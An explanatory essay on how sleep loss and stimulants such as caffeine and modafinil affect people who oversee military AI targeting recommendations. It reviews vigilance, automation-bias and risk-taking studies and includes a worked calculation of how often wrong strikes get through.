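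In one targeting error, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Tired staff may be more likely to ignore a warning, but nobody has published how long the people involved had worked or slept. The fast pace of the first day doesn't imply that staff were tired either, because the attackers chose when the war would start and could have planned for rested people to be on duty.

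### Whether distance makes rest easier to provide

An overseer far from the front can go home and sleep. Predator and Reaper drones can fly for 14 to 24 hours without refuelling, and their ground crews can change shifts during the flight, while a bomber's crew has to stay with the aircraft until it lands. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country. In late 2025, Ukrainian soldiers held front-line positions for 45 days with armed ground robots that they controlled from safe locations.

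The American surveys partly support this idea. Four fifths of the drone crew members slept seven hours or more on days off, which suggests that most could sleep properly when the schedule let them. Scheiman and colleagues recommended a return to eight-hour shifts, fewer hours a week and more staff. By the crews' own ratings, an eight-hour shift would have ended before the worst of the decline.

But two thirds of those crews slept six hours or less before work, even though they were thousands of kilometres from the fighting. They were out of danger but still had rotating shifts and staff shortages. This weakens the claim that operations rarely allow overseers to be rested. Remote crews' lack of rest seems to result largely from staffing and scheduling choices that armed forces could change. Ukraine would find this harder because it has too few soldiers.

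Remote oversight also needs a working radio or satellite link. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers jamming the strongest military reason for letting weapons act alone, because a weapon that depends on a distant operator may stop working when the link fails. If the weapon keeps operating without the link, even a well-rested overseer cannot stop it.

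## Staying alert after sleep loss

An overseer cannot check or weigh what they fail to notice, such as an alert or a lorry nearing houses. Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing such rare signals over a long watch. Sleep researchers usually call it "vigilant attention", which Hudson, Van Dongen and Honn (2020) define in *Sleep deprivation, vigilant attention, and brain function* as the ability to keep attention stable and focused over time.

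*Electrophysiological Mechanism of Attention of Sleep Deprivation* describes a study in which 24 hours without sleep lowered people's scores on tests of visual tracking and auditory alertness but did not significantly change their scores on logic tests. A sleep-deprived analyst could therefore reason well and still miss a target. However, sleep loss does impair some kinds of thinking, including flexible problem-solving and switching between tasks, according to Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022) in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*.

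### The reaction-time test

The standard measure of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance test. *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss* (Basner and Dinges, 2011) gives detailed rules for it. For ten minutes, a person watches an empty red box on a screen. At random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, a counter appears in the box and starts counting milliseconds, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible to stop it. This happens roughly 100 times in a test. A response that takes half a second or longer is a lapse. Pressing when there is no counter, or within a tenth of a second of its appearance, is a false start.

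Practice barely improves people's scores, and rested people differ little from one another, so a change in someone's score mostly reflects a change in alertness. Basner and Dinges measured this change in 31 people during 33 hours awake, and in 43 others after five nights with four hours in bed. They divided the average change by its standard deviation to get effect sizes. For lapses and response speed, these were 1.59 to 1.94 after total deprivation and 0.88 to 1.21 after restriction, a response to sleep loss that few laboratory measures match.

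They advise against using average reaction time as the main result, because a few very long responses distort it. Suppose a person responds in 250 milliseconds 19 times and then takes ten seconds once. The average is 738 milliseconds, about three times the person's usual reaction time. Average speed, which is the mean of 1,000 divided by each reaction time in milliseconds, is 3.8 responses a second, close to the 4 of someone who responds in 250 milliseconds every time.

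### Why lapses come without warning

Doran, Van Dongen and Dinges (2001), in *Sustained attention performance during sleep deprivation*, kept 13 people awake for 88 hours and tested them every two hours. A comparison group of 15 could nap for two hours in every twelve. The people without naps reacted more slowly on average and far more erratically, with normal responses, lapses and false starts in the same test. After 18 hours awake, their responses also became more variable as each test went on.

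Doran and colleagues attribute this to an unstable state in which the processes that start sleep keep interrupting a person's effort to stay awake. Alertness rises and falls within seconds, and the person is neither fully awake nor fully asleep. Hudson and colleagues suggest that small groups of heavily used nerve cells may briefly enter a sleep-like state while the rest of the brain stays awake. Under either explanation, nobody can predict which signal a tired overseer will miss, and a few quick responses don't show that the next will be quick.

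Open eyes are not a reliable sign of alertness either. *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance* reports lapses with the eyes open as well as closed in people who had been awake for about 20 hours.

Lack of effort does not explain the lapses. In the group without naps, lapses and false starts rose together (correlation 0.85). People who had stopped trying would miss signals but would have little reason to press too early, so Doran and colleagues think they were more likely trying harder to compensate. Someone who became quicker to press would make more false starts but fewer lapses, so an increase in both suggests the person is getting worse at telling a signal from its absence. An overseer gets worse in the same way when their chance of rejecting a wrong recommendation moves closer to their chance of rejecting a right one.

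### Time awake and the body clock

Alertness depends on the pressure to sleep, which grows with time awake, and on the body clock, which promotes wakefulness by day. *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces the origins of this model, now more than 40 years old, to experiments on animals. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews four decades of human experiments and finds results both for and against the model's predictions.

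Lapses in vigilance generally multiply during a night without sleep, peak the next morning, and become less frequent in the afternoon, even though the person has been awake longer. The body clock and the pressure to sleep also seem to reinforce each other, since the body clock matters more when that pressure is high.

The operator in the invented case has been awake for 20 hours at 4:10 a.m., so both processes are reducing their alertness. Rested people can generally stay highly alert for about 16 hours, and the body clock's low period starts at around 2 a.m. A limit on hours awake would treat this operator the same as one who had woken at 7 p.m. and been awake for 20 hours at 3 p.m. the next day, even though the second operator's body clock would be promoting alertness.

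Repeated short nights impair alertness more slowly than going without sleep altogether. Hudson and colleagues describe an experiment in which healthy adults spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks. Those with four or six hours had increasingly frequent lapses of attention. By the end, the four-hour group performed as badly as people who had gone two to three days without sleep. But they soon stopped feeling sleepier, so how awake people feel is not a reliable guide to how vigilant they are.

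In the American survey by Chappelle and colleagues, two thirds of drone crew members reported sleeping six hours or less before work. An overseer who sleeps too little every night, even one who feels used to it, may be less alert than one who has missed a single night. Recovery can take several nights. In an experiment that Hudson and colleagues describe, people who spent ten hours a night in bed for a week beforehand had fewer lapses of attention during a week of three-hour nights and recovered faster.

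### Long watches and reliable machines

Rested people lose vigilance too. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Rest breaks reverse it for a while, sleep reverses it for longer, and sleep loss makes it set in faster.

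Psychologists disagree about why attention declines during monotonous tasks. Boredom is the traditional explanation, but it doesn't easily explain why attention declines faster after a sleepless night. If heavily used groups of nerve cells briefly fall asleep, that would help explain both the decline and the effect of sleep loss, since a monotonous task uses the same cells repeatedly.

Supervising a reliable machine creates this kind of watch, because better software makes fewer errors for the overseer to notice. If the software is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an analyst checks 29 per shift, the analyst will meet an error about once every seven shifts. The crew supervising an automatic gun on a ship may wait far longer. Giving overseers more to do may not help, because a higher rate of signals can also make their attention decline faster.

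When the software detects a lorry and sounds an alarm, the operator doesn't have to search hours of video for it. But the operator still has to notice anything the software missed or wasn't designed to look for, such as a group of people walking towards the road.

The reaction-time test is an imperfect guide to any of this work. Its signals come every few seconds for ten minutes, whereas an overseer may wait hours for one that matters. A lapse in the test can also be as short as half a second, which would matter little to an operator with 15 seconds to decide. Longer lapses are dangerous because someone who drifts off for ten seconds loses most of that time. The results are therefore good evidence that an overseer's alertness has become unstable, but weaker evidence of how many alerts the overseer would miss.

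### Stimulants during one night awake

Two recent trials tested people in conditions close to the operator's. Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, recruited 32 volunteers from the Dutch air force, 21 of them pilots. The volunteers took modafinil (200 mg), caffeine (300 mg) and a placebo on separate nights, just after midnight, when they had been awake for about 17 hours. Neither they nor the researchers knew which capsule was which. Two volunteers missed the caffeine night.

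Both drugs reduced lapses and quickened reactions from 2 a.m., two hours after the dose, and the clearest benefits came between 4 and 6 a.m. Both also helped on a harder test, in which the volunteers steered a dot with a joystick while watching for a particular shape, but only from 4 a.m. or later. By 8 a.m. volunteers had fewer lapses and felt less sleepy on modafinil than on caffeine. Caffeine still reduced lapses, but volunteers no longer felt less sleepy on it than on the placebo.

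By a rough estimate from the trial's test statistics, the choice of capsule accounts for about 34 per cent of the variation in lapses between the same person's three nights and 30 per cent of the variation in response speed. On the harder test, it accounts for 19 per cent of the variation in reaction time and 12 per cent in missed shapes. The drugs therefore helped most on the simplest task. The researchers recorded no side effects, although a trial with 32 people could easily miss a rare one.

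*Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 Belgian student pilots as part of the military's preparations for regulating modafinil. They stayed awake at home on two separate nights. On one they took 400 mg of modafinil in two doses, the first at 8 p.m., and on the other a placebo. The table gives their average results on the ten-minute reaction-time test.

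| Time of test | Lapses, placebo | Lapses, modafinil | Reaction time, placebo (ms) | Reaction time, modafinil (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m., before any dose | 3 | 2 | 326 | 322 |
| Midnight | 5 | 2 | 352 | 323 |
| 2 a.m. | 9 | 2 | 368 | 330 |
| 4 a.m. | 12 | 3 | 383 | 333 |
| 6 a.m. | 13 | 3 | 379 | 338 |
| 8 a.m. | 9 | 3 | 372 | 335 |

At 4 a.m. the students on placebo were 57 milliseconds slower than they had been the previous morning. On modafinil they were 11 milliseconds slower, so the drug prevented about four fifths of the slowing. It also kept the average number of lapses close to the daytime level.

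But the students differed widely. At 4 a.m. on placebo, the standard deviation of the lapses was 13, larger than the average of 12, so a few students must have lapsed very often while others barely did. Some people are consistently more vulnerable to sleep loss than others, and this vulnerability is partly inherited. The benefit of modafinil also varied between students, but stayed fairly constant for each one from test to test. Van Cutsem and colleagues gave each student the drug on only one night, though, so a commander couldn't conclude from this trial that the same people would benefit next time.

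Five of the 11 students reported minor side effects on modafinil, such as headache, nausea or palpitations, compared with two on placebo. The students felt sleepier at noon and 4 p.m. the next day after modafinil than after placebo, but they had fewer lapses at 4 p.m.

The military evidence is broader for caffeine. In *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined seven trials, including the Dutch one, and found that caffeine improved vigilance and response speed after sleep loss by 0.73 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person on caffeine did better than about 77 per cent of those on placebo. The gain on military tasks such as shooting and obstacle courses was smaller, at 0.45 standard deviations, and was mainly in speed.

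The estimate of 0.73 is probably less certain than its 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.96 implies. Two of the seven trials appear to report on the same 20 men, and only one trial had a low risk of bias. Nearly all the participants were men, many of them from special forces.

### Stimulants after 64 hours awake

*Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (Wesensten and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 48 healthy young adults stayed awake for 85 hours. After 64 hours, at 11:50 p.m., each person received caffeine (600 mg), dextroamphetamine (20 mg), modafinil (400 mg) or a placebo, with 12 people in each group.

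All three drugs improved response speed and measured alertness compared with the placebo, and they worked equally well for about two to four hours. After that, the benefit lasted longer with drugs that the body eliminates more slowly. Results on tests of planning and mental control were mixed, so a drug that restored reaction speed did not necessarily improve thinking.

None of the drugs disturbed sleep when the participants went to bed, about 20 hours after the dose. But *Effects of dextroamphetamine, caffeine and modafinil* (Killgore, Rupp and colleagues, 2008) reports that dextroamphetamine did disturb later sleep in people who had been awake for 44 hours. People who have been awake for 85 hours may sleep soundly whatever they have taken.

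Killgore and Kamimori report in *Multiple caffeine doses maintain vigilance, attention, complex motor sequence expression* that repeated doses of caffeine maintained vigilance through 77 hours without sleep.

### How caffeine and modafinil differ

Caffeine and modafinil act on different chemicals in the brain. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways*, looked for signs of this difference in the brain's electrical activity. Fourteen young men stayed awake for 36 hours twice, once taking 400 mg of caffeine and once 400 mg of modafinil. They watched a series of shapes and judged whether each matched the one shown two places earlier. This task tests working memory, the ability to hold and update information over a few seconds, rather than vigilance.

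After 36 hours awake on modafinil, the men's accuracy rose from 89.8 to 94.1 per cent. On caffeine it fell from 92.6 to 89.8 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Caffeine strengthened an early brain response linked to directing attention at a stimulus, but weakened a later one linked to keeping attention on it. Neither response changed significantly on modafinil. Shao and colleagues conclude that caffeine raises general arousal, while modafinil sustains the later stages of processing.

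If that is right, caffeine might help an operator see an alert more than it helps with the several seconds of attention the video needs. But the evidence is thin. Nobody took a placebo, so the trial can't separate the drugs' effects from those of practice. The men also started from a lower score when they took modafinil, which left more room to improve. And the trial excluded regular caffeine users, who are common among military crews and may respond less to caffeine.

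### How far and how long a drug helps

After one night without sleep, a suitable dose of modafinil can restore most of the average person's speed and prevent most of the extra lapses on a ten-minute test. Caffeine also helps substantially. Either drug may need about two hours to take full effect at night, so an overseer who waits for an alert before taking it may be too late. Caffeine's benefit starts to fade by about eight hours, and modafinil's lasts longer. After two or more sleepless nights, a single dose reliably improves performance for a few hours, and dextroamphetamine has no clear advantage during those hours.

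None of these trials had participants wait all night for a signal that came only once or twice. A stimulant should counter the part of the decline in alertness that comes from sleep loss, but there is less reason to expect it to remove the part that also affects rested people. It would also not help an overseer who is watching the wrong screen.

The operator who took a tablet at midnight was probably near the drug's peak effect at ten past four, and on average would have noticed the alert almost as well as a rested person. If the tablet was caffeine and the shift continued past 8 a.m., its effect would be fading in the morning, when a sleepless night impairs vigilance most.

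## Checking a machine's recommendation when tired

An operator who notices an alert still has to compare the software's label with the video and radio signals. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it properly, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the overseer misses a problem because the software raised no alert, for instance when it fails to mark a rocket launcher. In an error of commission, the overseer accepts a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving a strike on a lorry full of furniture.

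Tired people have more lapses of attention, so sleep loss probably makes omissions more common. Its effect on commissions is harder to predict. Tired people might save effort by trusting the machine, or they might distrust themselves and check more.

People have died both when crews trusted a machine and when they distrusted it. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), faults in the Patriot missile's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In 1988, by contrast, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified as civilian. The crew rejected the identification under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Psychologists call unjustified distrust of software "algorithm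 aversion".

Rejecting more recommendations therefore doesn't in itself give an overseer more control. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

### A night shift on a simulated life-support system

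In 2011, psychologists in Berlin published an experiment on how sleep loss affects people who work with an automated aid. They had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When a part such as a valve failed, an alarm came on. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the faulty part by hand for the minute the repair took.

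The aid diagnosed each fault, and for half of the students it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. All of the students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. As side tasks, they recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 to 8 a.m., when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. In both sessions they worked without the aid for 40 minutes, with it for two hours, and without it again for the last 40 minutes. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

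Over the two sessions, the aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly before making its first mistake, near the end of its last block in the second session. Seven of the 16 students who encountered this mistake during the day ordered the wrong repair, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night.

The day group rejected the wrong diagnosis 56 per cent of the time and the night group 94 per cent. With the aid, both groups identified more than 98 per cent of faults correctly, so they can hardly ever have rejected a right diagnosis. The sleepless students therefore did far better than the rested ones on the measure of control used earlier, the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and right diagnoses.

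The students did better at night because they checked more. They took an average of 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 by day, and opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent by day. The seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis by day had checked less and less as the session went on, and had opened only 61.5 per cent of the readings that would have exposed it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

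The researchers concluded that tired people compensate by shifting effort from other tasks to the one they consider most important. They had originally thought that tired people might rely on the aid to save effort. The students rated the night session as harder work and were slower to click on the icon at night, and they became slower as the session went on. Checking may also have helped them stay awake.

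Another problem appeared when the researchers took the aid away for the last block. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs for them took longer to find faults at night than by day, while those whose aid had only named the cause did not. Highly automated software may therefore protect tired overseers while it works but leave them worse off when it fails, for example because of enemy jamming.

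### How far the result carries over to weapons

The groups were small. If sleep loss made no difference, a gap of 7 against 1 or wider would still appear by chance about 4 times in 100. If one more student had accepted the wrong diagnosis at night, that figure would have been 11 in 100, and few researchers would have treated the result as reliable.

The students were also only mildly impaired. Their average reaction time before the night session was 16 milliseconds longer than before the day session. The Belgian student pilots who stayed awake on a placebo slowed by 57 milliseconds at a similar hour, though the two reaction-time tests may not have been identical. The experiment does not show what happens after a second sleepless night, when compensating is presumably harder.

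The task made it easy to compensate by checking more. Six faults in 40 minutes left the students time to spare, and the researchers suspect that extra checking may be limited to work with a fairly low load. They had also warned the students before the first session, a week before the aid's mistake, that it could be wrong. Anyone who opened every reading could see that the diagnosis was mistaken, whereas drone video of a covered lorry may be inconclusive however long the operator looks at it.

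The time available may matter most. The tired students needed almost 23 seconds to check a diagnosis, while the operator in the invented case has about 15 seconds for the whole decision. If tired people catch errors by working more slowly, a short deadline takes away the extra time they need.

The experiment is still good evidence against the common assumption that tired people automatically trust the machine more. After one night awake, they may trust it less if they have time, a warning and something to check its recommendation against.

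### When the situation changes

The Berlin students had to catch one error in an otherwise unchanged situation, whereas an overseer may face a lasting change. Software that recognised launchers well last month may now misjudge a whole class of lorries because the enemy has started to carry rockets in a different model. The overseer has to learn from the results that the old pattern no longer holds.

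In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University tested this kind of learning. Thirteen adults stayed awake for 62 hours and thirteen others slept normally. Both groups watched a series of numbers and had less than a second to respond to each one or hold back. Some numbers had a hidden "go" value and the rest a "no go" value. Correct responses earned play money and errors lost it. Once participants had learned which numbers to respond to, the researchers swapped the two sets without telling them.

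The rested people adapted within 8 to 16 numbers. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, an article by Ferguson from the university, reports that the sleep-deprived people still had almost no success after 40. They had also found it harder to learn the original sets. Their skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating that reflects emotion, changed less when they learned whether they had been right. Whitney and colleagues call this feedback blunting, meaning that the person registers the error but it has less effect on what they do next.

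The effect also appears after one missed night, a much less extreme test than 62 hours awake. In a later experiment, 11 people who had been awake for 30.5 hours struggled to adapt when the correct responses changed without warning.

Telling people about the change helps, though not completely. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, compared 34 people who had been awake for 31.5 hours with 15 rested people. Participants watched pairs of letters and clicked the left mouse button only when an X followed an A. After 160 pairs, the researchers told them to click left only when a Y followed a B. The sleepless group responded correctly to 85 per cent of the new pairs, against the rested group's 95 per cent, so most of them had grasped the new rule. But they still clicked left for the old pair 10.9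 per cent of the time, against 1.3 per cent in the rested group.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate problem or a result of poor vigilance. Whitney and colleagues found that people with one variant of a dopamine receptor gene stayed flexible without sleep, although their attention lapsed like everyone else's. That suggests two separate effects, but the groups were small, with 34 sleep-deprived participants split among three variants. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* offers some support for the view that reduced vigilance may partly explain why sleep-deprived people make worse decisions.

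Several short nights may have a narrower effect than going without sleep. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that people who sleep too little still respond to rewards but put less effort into combining feedback over time. This matters for drone crews, who more often sleep too little than not at all.

These results are compatible with the Berlin ones. The Berlin students had time and could look up the answer, whereas the people in Washington State had to act within a second and could learn only from the outcome. A tired overseer might therefore catch a single wrong label by checking carefully, yet be slow to realise that the software has become unreliable. Poor feedback would make this worse, since an operator who approves a strike may not learn what the lorry was carrying until days later, if at all.

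### How often rested people accept wrong advice

Rested people accept plenty of wrong advice, and they are a fair comparison for tired overseers. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and most had the chance to change their answer.

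People with a middling background in the subject relied on the AI most. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this group changed its answers after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They explain this by saying that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. However, changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures measure reliance rather than bias.

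Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could see the correct answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

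Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison can't establish that because the public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known, and the cadets took it in 2025. Background in AI had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for cadet status. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

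Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI, because the paper counts everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include people whose first answer was already right and agreed with the AI.

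Other experiments found much heavier reliance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to be wrong on some puzzles. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

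Shaw and Nave ran two further experiments, the first with a 30-second time limit and the second with a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot rejected its answer.

| Condition | Rejected wrong answers (%) | Rejected right answers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 25.4 | 19.7 | 5.7 |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7 | 32.6 | −4.9 |
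| No payment or feedback | 20.0 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Payment and feedback | 42.3 | 7.8 | 34.5 |

Under the time limit, people rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, so their choices did not help separate the two. Some may have run out of time, and the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance. Payment and feedback helped a lot, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

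Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the controlled experiments used structured puzzles and did not map how people use AI elsewhere. An officer checking a target may care far more about the answer than someone paid 20 cents. But if sleep loss weakens people's response to feedback, feedback may help tired overseers less. No experiment appears to have tested this.

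### Experts and the direction of the error

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which they labelled as either an AI's or a person's. When the mark was too harsh, teachers' corrected marks ended up 22 per cent further from the fair mark if they believed the AI had set it. When it was too lenient, the label made no difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' belief that a strict AI was more able and responsible.

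Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that, among more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, the younger ones, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. If overseers also mistake severity for competence, they may question a "hostile" label less than a "harmless" one, which would endanger civilians more than the opposite bias. This is a guess from school marking, but researchers could test it with invented targets.

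Liking AI may have a similar effect. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from artificial ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling the faces apart.

On the other hand, some experts trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. People can be both overconfident in their own judgment and lazy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions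 too little weight, but also made less effort when the AI was confident.

The rate at which overseers accept wrong recommendations depends on the task, the deadline, the incentives and the person. The Berlin experiment is unusual in measuring how sleep loss changes that rate, and it found that the rate fell.

### Two hundred recommendations

Even a modest change in the rate at which an overseer catches errors matters over many decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software makes 200 recommendations, 4 of them wrong, and a rested overseer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each error. The chance of catching all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

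If four of 200 recommendations are wrong, an overseer who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 34 per cent chance of letting at least one through and approves 0.4 wrong strikes on average. For an overseer who catches only 70 per cent, the chance rises to 76 per cent and the average to 1.2. In a campaign with thousands of targets, both would approve wrong strikes, but the second would approve three times as many.

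The calculation assumes that each catch is independent. Misses may cluster, for example because the overseer is drowsy for an hour or because all four lorries look alike. In the extreme case where the overseer catches either all four or none, the chance that any gets through falls to 10 per cent at the higher catch rate and 30 per cent at the lower one. The average number of wrong strikes stays the same, because all four get through when the overseer fails.

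Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose an upgrade cuts the number of wrong recommendations from four to two, but the overseer comes to trust the software and catches 70 per cent of them instead of 90. On average, 0.6 wrong strikes would then get through, up from 0.4.

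## Taking risks and judging one's own condition

Careful checking often leaves some doubt. After comparing the label with the video, the operator may still see a one-in-five chance that the lorry carries furniture, and must decide whether to strike anyway. Sleep loss could affect how willing the operator is to take risks, how well they judge which risks are worth taking, and how confident they feel. Willingness to take risks, which psychologists call risk propensity, can change without any change in the quality of a person's decisions, and vice versa.

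Suppose a researcher offers someone 20 bets, ten that pay off on average and ten that lose. When rested, the player accepts nine of the good bets and one of the bad ones. After a night awake, the same player accepts five of each. The player takes ten bets both times, so risk propensity has not changed, but the tired player chooses no better than chance. If the tired player believes that 18 of the 20 decisions were right, when only ten were, the player is overconfident.

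An overseer decides well to the extent that they reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. A change in willingness to take risks alone would raise or lower both rejection rates together. It is also hard to say which choice is cautious. An operator who has become more anxious about losses might refuse to strike for fear of killing villagers, or strike for fear that the rockets will kill friendly troops.

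### The balloon and the cards

Most of the research uses two computer games. In one, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each button press inflates a balloon and adds a small sum to the player's winnings. The player can collect the money at any point but loses that balloon's winnings if it bursts, which becomes more likely with each press.

In a common version of the balloon task, the computer draws a number from 1 to 128 at each pump, without replacement, and the balloon bursts when the 1 comes up. A player who plans *k* pumps completes them safely with probability (128 − *k*)/128, so the average winnings are *k*(128 − *k*)/128 times the value of one pump. The best plan is 64 pumps, which wins 32 units on average, but most people stop much earlier. Someone who usually stops at 30 wins about 23 units, and if sleep loss made them stop at 20, they would win about 17. More caution therefore usually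 lowers a player's winnings, and the number of pumps measures willingness to gamble much better than judgment.

The Iowa Gambling Task tests whether people learn which gambles are bad. The player draws 100 cards from four decks. In the original version, two decks pay $100 a card but carry occasional losses totalling $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 a card but cost $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Nobody tells the player which decks are which. The score is the number of cards drawn from the good decks minus the number drawn from the bad ones, usually calculated for each block of 20 cards. Rested people tend to drift towards the good decks. Someone who keeps choosing the bad ones may enjoy large wins or may have failed to learn from the losses, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

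### Forty-four hours awake at Walter Reed

Researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research kept 54 healthy adults awake for 44 hours. Each person then took caffeine (600 mg, 12 people), dextroamphetamine (20 mg, 16 people), modafinil (400 mg, 12 people) or a placebo (14 people), and neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which.

Killgore, Grugle and colleagues (2008), in *Restoration of Risk-Propensity During Sleep Deprivation*, report that two hours later, at 5.35 a.m., the placebo group's risk-taking on the balloon task had fallen 32 per cent below its rested level. The group's scores fell by the same proportion on a questionnaire about seeking danger and by 16 per cent on one about seeking thrills. Dextroamphetamine brought risk-taking back to its rested level. On several measures it restored it significantly more than caffeine did, but did not differ significantly from modafinil.

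The drug restored people's ordinary appetite for risk but did not raise it above that level. That counts somewhat against the defence's argument after Tarnak Farm that amphetamine impairs pilots' judgment. But the trial tested only one moderate dose, in people who had already missed two nights of sleep, and the balloon task is a poor measure of judgment.

*Gambling when sleep deprived*, a 2012 paper, reports different results for the card task. Volunteers chose well when rested but badly after 23 hours awake. They chose badly again after 46 hours awake, two hours after taking one of three drugs or a placebo. All three drugs reduced sleepiness and improved reaction times, but the volunteers who took them chose cards no better than the placebo group did. After a night of recovery sleep, the volunteers chose normally again.

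The Walter Reed team also tested planning (Killgore et al., 2009). In the Tower of London and the Tower of Hanoi, people move balls or rings between pegs to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, they sort cards by a rule they have to guess, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. The table compares the drugs across all these tests.

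| Test | Caffeine | Dextroamphetamine | Modafinil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Faster, fewer lapses | Faster, fewer lapses | Faster, fewer lapses |
| Balloon task and risk questionnaires | Weaker effect than dextroamphetamine on several measures | Back to rested level | Not clearly different from dextroamphetamine |
| Iowa cards | No better than placebo | No better than placebo | No better than placebo |
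| Tower of London | No clear gain | Fewer moves | Fewer moves, more thought before moving |
| Tower of Hanoi | Fewer moves | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Card sorting | No clear gain | No clear gain | Fewest errors from sticking to an old rule |

Modafinil's result on card sorting is encouraging because the test requires people to drop an old rule, as an overseer must when software becomes unreliable. But people took the planning tests at different times, between 45 and 50 hours awake, so a drug may have helped on one test and failed on another partly because of the timing.

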